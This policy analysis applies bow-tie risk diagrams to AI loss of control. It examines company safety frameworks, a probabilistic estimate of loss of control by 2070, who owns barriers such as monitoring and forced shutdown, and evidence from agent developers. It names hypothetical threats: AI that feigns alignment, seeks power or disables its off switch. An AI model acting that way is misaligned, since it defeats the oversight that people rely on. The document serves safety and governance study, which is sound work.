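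OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI sets four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. If that means more protective than the rival's, a rival with weak safeguards greatly lowers the minimum. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, a company at 8 could drop to 4 if its rival were at 3.

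It is unclear whether this clause will survive the rewrite. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI still judged using the existing framework.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, works the other way round. It sets out when rivals' behaviour *strengthens* the company's commitments:

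- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lasts only as long as the lead.
- If *all* competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

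None of these commitments covers a close race in which one company is careless, which is when a binding rule would help most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this leaves the decision open. The second commitment is also fragile because it depends on every competitor being demonstrably safe. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting that condition, the probability that all five do is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent.

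Anthropic justifies the change by arguing, fairly, that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy also contains a degradation control that requires Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust to both approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals would create the risk anyway. But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, the least careful company decides how strong everyone's barriers are.

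A single release could then spread through the bow-tie like this:

1. A competitor releases a powerful model with few safeguards.
2. OpenAI may now loosen its requirements, and Anthropic no longer has to match the safest companies, because not all its competitors are safe. Two stop rules have become weaker.
3. Managers look for other savings. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute, which a competitor without monitoring can spend on training.
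4. The company's legal duty in California loosens along with its framework.
5. Officials become reluctant to block a domestic model while a riskier foreign one stays on sale.

By the fifth step, the developer's tests, its monitoring and the government's power to block have all weakened, even if no one has broken a rule. These are the only three barriers on the diagram's line for a model with harmful tendencies.

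Competition also pushes companies towards technical methods with a low safety tax, and in Dung and Mai's matrix these methods tend to fail together. A company under pressure could therefore keep the same number of methods while losing most of the variety that made them useful.

One failure doesn't inevitably reach several barriers. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. A shared shock can also strengthen several barriers, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

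### When progress outruns every reaction time

The other path starts when AI development speeds up, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research. Faster progress leaves less time at every barrier to detect, decide and act, even if each office works as well as before.

Written evidence would go out of date first. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The latest report may be seven months out of date just before the next one comes out. If progress doubles in speed, those seven months contain as much change as 14 did before. Anthropic partly covers the gap with a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. An external reviewer has about 30 days to comment on a report, and twice as much would change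 in that time too.

The rules fall behind too. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, and the company announced a rewrite when its models were already approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. Governments rarely update their rules faster. Audits might find that each body met all its deadlines, even though the deadlines had become too long.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by an open-source AI research group, includes speed as a variable. It simulates a pool of cooperative AI systems and a pool of uncooperative ones. Among other things, the outcome depends on how fast each pool grows, how much misbehaviour people can detect and fix, and how quickly they fix it. A much simpler version shows the effect. Let the uncooperative pool grow at a monthly rate $g$, and let people cover a share $c$ of it and correct what they cover at a monthly rate $k$. The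 pool then changes each month by about

$$g - c\,k$$

With $g = 0.3$, $c = 0.8$ and $k = 0.5$, the result is −0.1, so the pool shrinks by about 10 per cent a month. If faster development doubles $g$ to 0.6, the pool grows by about 20 per cent a month, even though people are no worse at finding and fixing the problem.

Each body can respond by using AI to work faster, as companies already do and regulators with small staffs will be tempted to do. But if the company, the outside evaluator and the government all use the same few models to read the evidence, every one of their barriers is marked in the last column of the matrix. Three barriers could then fail to catch the same danger because of a blind spot in one model. Using models from different developers would help, although models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots. Slower development avoids this problem and gives the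 people behind every barrier more time.

### Loss of control by 2070, at 12.8 per cent

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (June 2026) uses a bow-tie to estimate a 12.8 per cent probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 (90 per cent interval 11.3 to 14.4 per cent). It describes itself as the first public bow-tie of this kind with a full set of numbers. Its appendix lists every input, so anyone can check the calculation.

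The diagram has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers, and six consequences, each with two or three mitigating barriers. For the left side, the researchers use the formula from the petrol tank example, multiplying along each line and adding the six results, but with probabilities up to 2070 instead of yearly frequencies.

Each input has a low, a most likely and a high value. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times.

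The table uses the most likely values. The fourth column follows the researchers' method. The last column shows the result if the barriers on a line share their weaknesses completely, so that whatever defeats the strongest barrier defeats the others too.

| Threat | Probability by 2070 | Failure probabilities of its barriers | Independent barriers | Barriers that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
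| AI that rapidly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| AI that seeks power | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| AI that pretends to be aligned | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| AI whose values people can't change | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| AI that disables its off switch | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| People who misuse AI | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
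| Total (from unrounded figures) | | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The 12.4 per cent is slightly below the published figure because several of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards, so the arithmetic is sound. But the calculation assumes that the barriers on each line fail independently, and the probability triples if they fail together.

Rounder numbers make it easier to see why. Let each threat have a probability of 0.15 and each barrier fail half the time, with three barriers on five lines and two on the sixth. The formula gives

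$$5 \times 0.15 \times 0.5^3 + 0.15 \times 0.5^2 = 0.131$$

or about 13 per cent. If the barriers on each line fail together, each line has in effect one barrier, and the sum is $6 \times 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

Complete dependence and complete independence are both extreme cases. If there is an even chance of either, the values in the table give about 25 per cent.

The diagram gives reasons to expect dependence between barriers. Its 17 preventive boxes contain only 11 different barriers, because some appear on several lines. The three barriers against AI that pretends to be aligned are training a model to accept correction, inspecting its internal workings, and alignment methods that still work on more capable systems. All three become less reliable if alignment turns out to be much harder than researchers hope. The appendix bases the third barrier's failure probability on an estimated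 40 per cent chance of this.

### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of three percentage points looks remarkably precise for an unprecedented event over more than 40 years. It is this narrow because of a second independence assumption, which concerns the inputs. The simulation draws each of the 23 values for the left side independently, so when one is too high, another is usually too low, and the errors largely cancel out.

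Errors in these inputs are unlikely to cancel out this fully, because anyone who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about the next, and many of the values come from the same few books and reports. If all the inputs move up and down together within the researchers' own ranges, the 90 per cent interval widens to about 6 to 23 per cent. The formula gives 4.3 per cent with every input at its lowest value and 30.1 per cent with every input at its highest. Running the simulation a million times would not correct the published interval, because each run would still treat the inputs as independent.

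The ranges are mostly guesses. According to the appendix, no direct quotation supports the figures chosen for 11 of the 17 preventive barriers. The 60 per cent failure rate for containment draws on discussions of a game in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Those discussions are weak evidence about containment in a data centre.

The result agrees with published expert estimates, but some of its inputs came from the same experts, including Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith, so the agreement does not independently confirm it.

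The sensitivity analysis should be read with similar care. When the researchers set all six threat probabilities to their lowest or highest values, the result ranged from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. Varying alignment methods changed the result by about 10.5 per cent of its value in either direction, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for international governance and shutdown mechanisms and about 4 per cent for access controls. They conclude that the likelihood of the threats matters most.

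That ranking depends on how they grouped the inputs. They varied six threats at once, but barriers only in groups of one to three boxes. Varying all 17 barriers at once, with the threats at their average values, gives results from 6.9 to 21.6 per cent, a wider range than the threats produce. Governance has a small effect in the published ranking partly because it fills only two of the 17 boxes, but a minister who read the ranking might conclude that governance hardly matters.

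### Does mitigation mostly work?

The abstract reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, "conditional on the top event", and suggests that mitigation works in most scenarios. If the figure were conditional, it would mean that losing control of AI is usually a minor problem.

According to the methods section, the score includes the probability of losing control, so it isn't conditional on that loss. The inputs in the appendix confirm this. Multiplying the severity of each of the six consequences by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adding the results, gives 14.06. Multiplying that by 0.128, the probability of losing control, gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. A conditional score would be about 14, above the scale's maximum of 10, because the formula adds six consequences.

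The paper compares 1.85 with the raw severities of 7 to 10 and concludes that barriers reduce the impact by roughly 75 to 80 per cent. This comparison credits mitigation with the cases in which nobody lost control. The paper should instead compare 14.06 with 52, the sum of the six severities without any barriers, which gives a reduction of 73 per cent. Its estimate is therefore nearly right, but mostly by luck. The estimate is also little evidence about the world, because any two barriers that each fail about half the time let through about a quarter of the harm if they fail independently. If the barriers on each line fail together, about half gets through.

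Each of the six consequences of a loss of control is still more likely to be stopped than not, but the model doesn't show that all six usually would be. The probability of getting past the barriers ranges from 22.5 per cent for a collapse of infrastructure to 39 per cent for AI permanently locking in values that aren't human. On average, 1.6 of the six would happen after a loss of control. The chance of at least one is 85 per cent if they are independent, and still 39 per cent if they overlap as much as possible.

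International governance is also a barrier on both sides of the diagram. It appears on two lines on the left, and on the right it is one of three barriers against human disempowerment or extinction, the worst consequence. If people lose control through either of the two left-hand lines, international governance has already failed. Treating it as failed on the right as well raises the probability of disempowerment or extinction in those cases from about 23 to nearly 46 per cent.

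### What a numerical model is still good for

The researchers concede much of this. They list among their assumptions that barriers are independent and threats are mutually exclusive, call their estimates subjective, and warn that the model may underestimate correlated failures. They describe the narrow intervals as robust only "under the given assumptions". The abstract is worded less carefully, and readers are more likely to remember its figures.

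Treating the threats as mutually exclusive has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. An AI system could both seek power and pretend to be aligned, so adding the probabilities for the two threats counts some cases twice. Treating the six threats as independent instead lowers the 12.4 per cent to 11.8.

Numbers can still be useful if people don't mistake them for measurements. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that numbers make disagreements easier to locate and predictions easier to check. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is easier to refute than a forecast that it will rise "significantly". A model can also show which uncertain step most needs another test. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where American rules limit catastrophic failure conditions to fewer than one per billion flight hours, but aviation has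 far more data than AI does.

Nuclear power offers a closer parallel. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts how the first large study of reactor accidents, published in 1975, drew intense criticism, and how the American regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. The study was still useful because it stated its assumptions, so reviewers could challenge them one by one. Critics can do the same with the AI bow-tie, where replacing one assumption in the appendix raises the figure from 12 to 38 per cent. They could not do this with a diagram that only marked barriers as strong or weak.

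Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend broad probability bands, such as one for each power of ten, where no historical data exist. They add that an AI system can discover ways to fail that nobody has diagrammed, so its probability of failure can change while it runs. With bands that wide, the result is less precise than 12.8 per cent, but it falls between 10 and 100 per cent whether the barriers fail independently or together.

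## Who owns each barrier?

Any estimate of how often a barrier fails assumes that someone maintains it. In industry, this is the job of the **barrier owner**, the named person or body that must keep the barrier working and has the power to do so. For several barriers on the AI bow-tie, it is hard to find out who the owner is.

### Ownership in a plant

McLeod and Randle want every barrier and every degradation control to have an owner. The owner is rarely the person who operates the barrier. On a drilling rig, for example, a technician called a mudlogger watches for signs that fluid is entering the well and warns the driller, who decides what to do. The owner would be a manager who makes sure the sensors work, both people are on shift and they have practised.

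Owners inspect, test and repair their barriers. PSA, the regulator now called Havtil, recommends testing and maintenance for equipment, and drills and table-top exercises for people. If a barrier is out of service, somebody must arrange a substitute that reduces the risk. The owner also needs a standard to test against, such as PSA's example that security guards must check an alarm and call the police within two minutes. Havtil expects such requirements to be verifiable, so an owner can't just report that a barrier is fine.

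Some companies give barrier owners more leverage with a chart that CCPS calls a manual of permitted operations. It lists the barriers that must be working before an activity may start. If one isn't working, the activity may not start until someone repairs it or puts an equivalent in place. A rule like this would have kept petrol out of Tank 912 while its gauge was sticking.

Regular checks matter a great deal for barriers that can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that the emergency phone list linking a developer to its cloud provider goes out of date $\lambda$ times a year, and that an owner checks and corrects it every $\tau$ years. If checks are frequent, the list is wrong for a share of the time equal to about

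$$\frac{\lambda \tau}{2}$$

because each error lasts, on average, half the time between checks. With one error every two years and a check every three months, this is $0.5 \times 0.25 / 2$, or about 6 per cent. If nobody owns the list, the chance that it is wrong after four years is $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86 per cent.

Dividing ownership of a barrier can cause problems even inside one company. PSA describes a safety-critical valve that belongs to one group of specialists, while a second group looks after its instruments and a third looks after the pipeline. Each group may find its own part in order while the barrier as a whole doesn't work, although a plant manager can at least overrule all three.

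Nobody has the authority to repair all of a barrier that spans a company, a regulator and a legislature. For example, the director of a public body that tests models before release looks like the barrier's owner, but may be unable to raise the testers' salaries and can't close a gap in the law, because parliament approves the funding and writes the law.

### How marine policy divides the work

Governments have faced this problem in marine management for decades. *Putting on a bow-tie to sort out who does what and why* (Cormier, Elliott and Rice, 2019) is probably the fullest application of bow-ties to public policy. Its top event is a harmful change in the state of an ecosystem.

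They divide the measures into operational and management controls. *Operational controls* are what fishing fleets, farms, ports and other users of the sea do every day to limit damage, such as treating waste water. These are the barriers on the main lines of the diagram. *Management controls* are the laws, permits and agreements that authorities use to keep the operational controls effective, and they take the place of degradation controls. A permit, for example, can reduce pollution indirectly by keeping a treatment plant running properly.

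Nutrient pollution shows why someone has to be responsible for the total as well as for each source. Towns and farms release nutrients, and too much in an estuary can cause toxic algal blooms or use up the oxygen. Canada developed water quality guidelines in the early 1990s that limited harm to fish close to each source. The guidelines didn't cover the total from the whole catchment, so every operator could comply while the estuary got worse as the sources grew in number and size. Similarly, AI developers could each stay within their own limits while their agents together overwhelmed the people who defend public networks.

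Cormier and colleagues also put people on the diagram who don't run any barrier. Their example is a company that dredges gravel from the seabed. The last column adds a rough AI equivalent.

| Role | At the dredging site | Place on the bow-tie | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who take things out or put things in | The dredging company removes gravel and stirs up silt. | They create the threats and run the preventive barriers. | Developer |
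| Regulators | The licensing authority sets conditions, such as curtains in the water that hold back silt. | They lead the work on both sides. | European Commission |
| Those harmed | Fishermen lose catch if silt covers the spawning grounds. | They help design the mitigating barriers. | Hospital that an AI agent attacks |
| Those who benefit | Shipping companies get safer channels, and builders get cheaper gravel. | They also help design the mitigating barriers. | Businesses that use the model |
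| Influencers | Campaigners and researchers argue for stricter or looser limits. | They can press for changes anywhere. | Safety groups and industry lobbies |

Cormier and colleagues say that the people who might suffer should also help decide how much change is tolerable. Strict limits cost the dredging company money, so the two sides might agree on slightly looser limits along with better mitigation. AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds, without asking the hospitals and ports that would have to cope if something went wrong.

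A single authority is rarely in charge of all the preventive controls, even if, like England's Marine Management Organisation, it is responsible for the state of the sea. In Canada, the federal government manages fisheries and protects marine waters, while provinces and territories manage activities on land, so a federal official responsible for an estuary cannot order a province to restrict fertiliser.

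The two sides of the diagram often have different owners too. Cormier (2019), in *Marine Environmental Risk Assessment and Management*, assigns prevention to environmental regulation, and mitigation and recovery to conservation measures. Marine protected areas fall short partly because pollution and noise come from outside, where their managers have no authority. Similarly, a country without a frontier developer can prepare its hospitals and power grid for a runaway AI system, but the preventive barriers are in other countries.

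Cormier and colleagues warn against judging a measure only by the state of the sea. Officials may abandon a measure that works if the water gets worse for some other reason, or keep a useless one while the water stays clean. The same problem applies to barriers against loss of control. A year without a catastrophe is poor evidence that a company's monitoring works, so the owner of that monitoring should be accountable for test results instead.

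The marine bow-tie is a proposal with illustrative examples, and the paper doesn't compare places that used it with places that didn't. At sea, users run the barriers and authorities keep them effective. This division of labour needs to change for AI. A developer that has lost control of its system may have no working barriers left to run, so public bodies have to operate some themselves.

### Who can pause a model?

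Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried to identify who is in charge inside an AI company. They chose other hazard analysis methods over the bow-tie, but their results apply directly to it. They used published safety frameworks, risk reports, model documentation and laws to describe a generic frontier developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They then listed 21 control relationships and recorded who acts in each one, what they act on, and how they learn what happened.

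Four actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive systems a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The technical checks were much better documented. For example, a program blocks commands that aren't on an approved list, and a human decides on the exceptions. But Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find out who maintains the list, the access controls, the sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent runs) or the automatic tests of security-relevant code.

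A list that nobody maintains can loosen without anyone deciding it should. Staff add exceptions to get work done, and they delete alarm rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the agents produce more code. Each step may be reasonable, but the same policies govern the agents, the code review and the monitoring, so all three barriers can weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from the structure of the company and haven't observed it in practice.

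They also found that an executive safety officer may approve the temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody was named who could narrow a model's use. Their table does let the same officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the remaining gap is that nobody is named who can pull back a model already in use. The table also has no channel for informing the officer how either kind of decision turned out.

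Carlucci and colleagues note that barriers may have owners who haven't been disclosed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and OpenAI paused training, which suggests that some do, since somebody at each company could give the order. The analysis also relies on documents from before that summer and on judgement, so other researchers might have diagrammed the company differently.

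Outsiders still have good reasons to want the name, or at least the job title, of a barrier's owner. A cloud provider that gets a call asking for a shutdown has to know whether the caller may order one. An auditor has to know whom to test. And if the post becomes vacant, nobody outside the company will notice unless they knew it existed.

### Four tests and a register

A name is only a start. An owner who can keep a barrier working passes four tests:

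1. **Authority.** The owner can have the barrier repaired, or stop the activity until it is.
2. **Information.** The owner hears about a failure in time to do something. The operations manager at Buncefield did not know how often the gauge was sticking.
3. **Resources.** The owner has the staff and money to test and repair the barrier.
4. **An outside check.** Somebody who doesn't report to the owner tests the barrier too. At Boeing, the employees who checked the 737 MAX for the government worked for the manufacturer.

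The laws and codes mostly assign duties to companies rather than to particular people within them. California's SB 53 places its duties on the developer as a whole. The EU Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories promise to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks within the company and to give those people adequate resources, but each company chooses which posts carry the responsibility. Companies' own frameworks specify some roles. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. Both companies also have board oversight.

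The register below covers seven barriers from the working bow-tie. For the company's own barriers, "none named" is based on Carlucci and colleagues' reading, and a newer framework may have filled a gap.

| Barrier | Owner in public documents | Authority | Information | Resources | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests and stop rule | Company leaders, with a safety officer or committee | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |
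| Isolation | None named for the access policy | – | – | – | – |
| Monitoring and halt | None named for pausing a model in use | – | – | – | – |
| Power to restrict a model in the EU | European Commission | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| Power to withdraw a model in the US | Commerce Department, which sent the June 2026 letter | Partly | Partly | Unknown | No |
| Host cuts off servers | Host, under its contract | Yes | Partly | Unknown | No |
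| Forced shutdown | None named | – | – | – | – |

No owner in the table clearly passes all four tests. The Commission relies on the developer for much of its evidence, the Commerce Department's readiness is secret, and a host may not notice a runaway agent. Courts can review whether the Commission's decisions are lawful, but that would not show whether the Commission could act within a day. The developer is rated "partly" for outside checks because METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims, while other companies may have less scrutiny.

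Each owner could easily resolve the "unknown" entries under resources by publishing how many people work on the barrier, when they last tested it and how long the test took. This information would not help an attacker much.

Assigning owners to the three rows without one is harder. A company can take an afternoon to appoint someone to maintain its access policy, but a forced shutdown has no owner because legislators haven't decided who should have the power to order one. Naming an official without that power would make the register look complete without improving the barrier.

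### Owners who gain when a barrier fails

Some owners have a reason to let their barrier weaken. A developer's leaders profit from the launch that their stop rule might delay, much as the American drilling regulator collected revenue from the projects it was supposed to slow down. A cloud provider may have a milder conflict of interest, because it can bill a customer for every hour a runaway agent uses its servers.

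An outsider put in charge of such barriers would usually know less about the system than these owners and take longer to reach the controls. The dredging example has a better arrangement, in which the company maintains its silt curtain, even though it would save money without one, and the authority that granted the licence can enforce its conditions. An AI developer could likewise run its own monitoring while an outside body decides how well the monitoring has to work and tests it without warning.

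It helps if a company sets its rules for halting work before anyone knows how much a particular halt would hurt. Under a manual of permitted operations, a training run can't start while the monitoring is down, so the monitoring's owner doesn't have to persuade the head of product on launch day. Managers can still overrule the manual, but they have to do so openly and under their own names.

The owner's incentives also matter. A safety officer whose bonus depends on launching on time loses money by finding a problem that delays the launch. It would work better to pay the officer for finding faults during surprise tests that someone else chooses.

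### Barriers with several owners

Technical knowledge and legal power often belong to different bodies. The Future Society reports from its London meeting that AI safety institutes have the most expertise but no enforcement powers, while the regulators with those powers lack the expertise to use them well. Few formal channels connect the two groups. Combining their roles could reduce the institutes' access to models, which companies grant voluntarily and might withdraw if the institutes could punish them.

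Knowledge is also divided between companies. The developer knows how its model behaves in tests, and the businesses that deploy it see what happens in use. Their contracts typically prevent them from seeing each other's data. After an accident, each can plausibly blame the other, and neither may be able to trace the cause.

Adding owners can make a response less likely. Suppose that a copy of a model is running out of control on rented servers, and that a sole owner would order a shutdown in time in 90 per cent of cases. Now give the same power to the developer, the host and a ministry. If each expects the others to act, each might do so only 40 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody acts, if they decide independently, is

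$$(1 - 0.4)^3 = 0.216$$

or about twice the 10 per cent for a sole owner. If all three must agree and each does so 90 per cent of the time, the shutdown fails in $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 per cent of cases. Sharing helps only if each of them can act alone and behaves as if nobody else will. The chance of inaction is then $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand.

The diagram should name one owner for the whole barrier, even if several organisations carry out its parts. That owner doesn't need authority over the others, but it must be able to call a drill and report publicly if one of them doesn't take part.

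### Barriers that belong to everybody

AI policy documents often describe "societal resilience" as something that society should provide, which leaves no specific person or organization accountable for tasks such as testing backup generators. Public awareness can lead officials to repair a barrier, but it also has no one responsible for maintaining it.

Analysts can usually break such a barrier into pieces that have owners. A hospital director can own the ability to treat patients for a week without computers, a grid operator can own the annual exercise without AI, and a bank can keep enough cash in its branches. Each can run a test and publish the result.

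No director is responsible for the whole country, so no director owns the risk that it gradually loses the habit of running its institutions without AI. A parliament could give one minister the duty to collect the test results every year and report which services have become more dependent on AI. The minister would be responsible only for the measurement, but parliament would at least know when a decline happened and whom to ask about it.

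### One authority, several, or the courts

Governments have three broad options for filling the gaps.

**A single lead authority** would own every public barrier against loss of control. Companies and hosts would have one number to call, and officials wouldn't spend the first hours of an emergency working out who was in charge. The Future Society's report warns that unclear authority wastes critical time in a crisis, which is a strong argument for a single authority when a system doubles its number of sites every six hours.

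During UN negotiations on the law of the sea, delegates debated whether to place all the sectoral regulators under one environmental authority. Cormier and colleagues report that nobody had solved the main difficulty, which is that fisheries and shipping regulators must still be able to carry out their economic and social duties. A single AI authority would face similar disputes with the bodies that regulate banks, hospitals and power stations. It would also be a common cause of failure, because all its barriers would weaken together if a government underfunded it or an industry captured it.

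**Shared duties with a coordinator** would keep the existing bodies and add an office to connect them. The Future Society favours a similar model, in which safety institutes provide expertise and regulators enforce the rules, with formal arrangements between them. Each body keeps its contacts and knowledge, and a budget cut at one doesn't disable the rest.

The drawback is that coordination can be slow. According to Cormier and colleagues, the EU took almost a decade to propose ways of aligning its rules on the marine environment with its rules on the use of sea space, and the alignment was still at an early stage when they wrote. A coordinator who can only invite people to meetings might take as long. The office would need at least the power to order joint drills and to assign a barrier without an owner to a particular body.

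Liability would let companies choose who owns each barrier. Because they would have to pay for any harm, they might find weak barriers that no regulator has thought of. Legislators also wouldn't have to keep updating a list of required posts in an industry that changes every few months.

But under the usual rules, a victim has to prove that a particular company was careless. That is very hard when harm results from the combined decisions of several companies, none of which may have been careless on its own. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease the burden of proof, but withdrew it in early 2025. The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability for serious incidents, which would remove the need to prove fault.

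Even strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose that better monitoring costs 200 million dollars a year and lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The monitoring saves the public a billion dollars a year on average. But a company worth 100 billion can't lose more than that, so the monitoring saves it an average of only 100 million a year, which is less than the monitoring costs. Compulsory insurance would strengthen the incentive, if an insurer were willing to cover such a loss. Liability can also make companies less willing to report incidents, because a report may become evidence against them.

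The best owner probably differs between the two sides of the bow-tie. Preventive barriers mostly operate inside companies, where staff know the systems and have some time to act. A named executive at each developer should own these barriers and a regulator should test them, which suits them better than a distant authority running everything. Mitigating barriers operate after loss of control, when hours matter and the developer may be powerless, so each country needs one official who can order a shutdown as soon as a published trigger is met. A coordinator can keep the register for both sides. Liability is worth adding because it gives companies a reason to maintain barriers missing from the register, but it can't replace the official, since a court decides who pays only after the damage is done.

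## Does drawing the diagram improve decisions?

A regulator that adopted these methods would spend months drawing diagrams, rating barriers and finding owners for them. It is hard to say whether its officials would then make better decisions, because researchers have mostly counted what people write on a bow-tie and seldom tracked how anyone used it afterwards.

### Evidence from hospitals, aviation and a classroom

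The British health service's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (Health Economics Unit, 2024) describes how Kerckhoffs and colleagues used bow-ties to study an intensive care unit after nine incidents. These involved moving patients around the hospital, breathing tubes that came out unintentionally, and communication. The researchers found 79 missing barriers that the unit could have introduced, and made 37 recommendations. Of the missing barriers, 52 concerned moving patients and led to only eight recommendations, so many of them were probably supporting measures by CCPS standards. A count of missing barriers also doesn't show that patients became safer.

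In *Where did bowtie come from*, the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, credits its bow-ties with promoting a shared understanding of aviation risks. This is plausible, but the regulator is judging its own product.

Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, came closer to a test. They had about 30 computer science students and three security experts draw a bow-tie for cheating in a digital exam. The students, who had never drawn one before, worked in small groups for half an hour, while each expert worked alone for about an hour.

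| Average per diagram | Students (13 diagrams) | Experts (3 diagrams) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.8 | 6 |
| Preventive barriers | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Consequences | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Mitigating barriers | 0.5 | 2 |

The students learned the notation quickly but neglected the right side, which was empty in three of their 13 diagrams. No group gave any threat more than one barrier, and one of the experts forgot to add barriers. A beginner's AI bow-tie might therefore have little on its right side even for a country with good emergency plans.

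Meland and colleagues compared students' bow-ties with misuse cases, which are computer security diagrams that show what an attacker might do. Students put an average of 9.6 elements on either kind, so the bow-tie didn't help them think of more. The comparison is loose because the misuse cases were about a different subject, a web shop.

Nobody in the experiment had to make a decision. In a better test, two groups of officials would receive the same facts about a poorly protected system, one group in a bow-tie diagram and the other in a written report. Each group would spend a fixed budget on repairs, and the researchers would know in advance which repairs would help most.

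### Thirty-five developers of AI agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (June 2026) interviewed 35 AI product developers from different teams at IBM. Each developer put one risk their team had tried to reduce at the centre of a bow-tie, then added causes and consequences. The interviewer asked which controls the team had applied to each cause and consequence, what had made those controls difficult, and what the team had given up for them.

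The table shows the main controls. Lee and colleagues give one total for each kind without separating the two sides, so the last column is a judgement based on how each control works.

| Control | Developers | Likely side |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, answers or output formats | 15 | Preventive |
| Checks on the agent's work, often by another AI model | 14 | Preventive |
| Ordinary software practice, such as code review and backups | 14 | Both |
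| Visible records, explanations and sources | 13 | Mostly mitigating |
| Filters on data going in and out | 11 | Preventive |
| Limits on access to data and tools | 9 | Preventive |
| Narrowly defined tools and reversible actions | 8 | Both |
| Human approval or correction | 7 | Preventive |
| Time or budget limits that stop the agent | 3 | Mostly mitigating |

Many of the controls work by making the agent less capable or less independent. One agent, for example, could never use a confidential sales database together with Google Search. Twelve developers described a trade-off between such controls and the agent's performance, and engineering costs came up in 22 interviews. Ten developers struggled to assess the risks, and 13 said that mature controls didn't exist yet. Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also ran on AI models, and one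 developer called such a control "another point of failure". Inconsistency was the most common worry about the controls themselves.

The diagram seems to have worked well as an interview aid. Asking about difficulties with each control in turn links each complaint to a particular barrier, so it can be treated as a degradation factor for that barrier. For instance, one developer's checking model had too little training data from its field to judge whether the agent's explanations were relevant. But Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, and an ordinary interview might have produced the same answers.

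The interviewer asked only about controls that teams had already applied, so the exercise wasn't designed to find missing barriers. All the developers came from one company and described their own work. Some of the risks offered were also poor top events. For example, "Lack of AI agent transparency" is a lasting condition, so no moment separates prevention from mitigation.

### When every part works

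The main objection to bow-ties is that they can miss accidents in which no part fails. Carlucci and colleagues rejected bow-ties, fault trees and event trees for their analysis of an AI developer, arguing that all three trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable trigger. Dangers can also arise from the way working parts interact, and a gradual loss of control may have no trigger. Carlucci and colleagues didn't draw a bow-tie to see what it would miss.

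A better example for their case is a real accident that Leveson (2026) describes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

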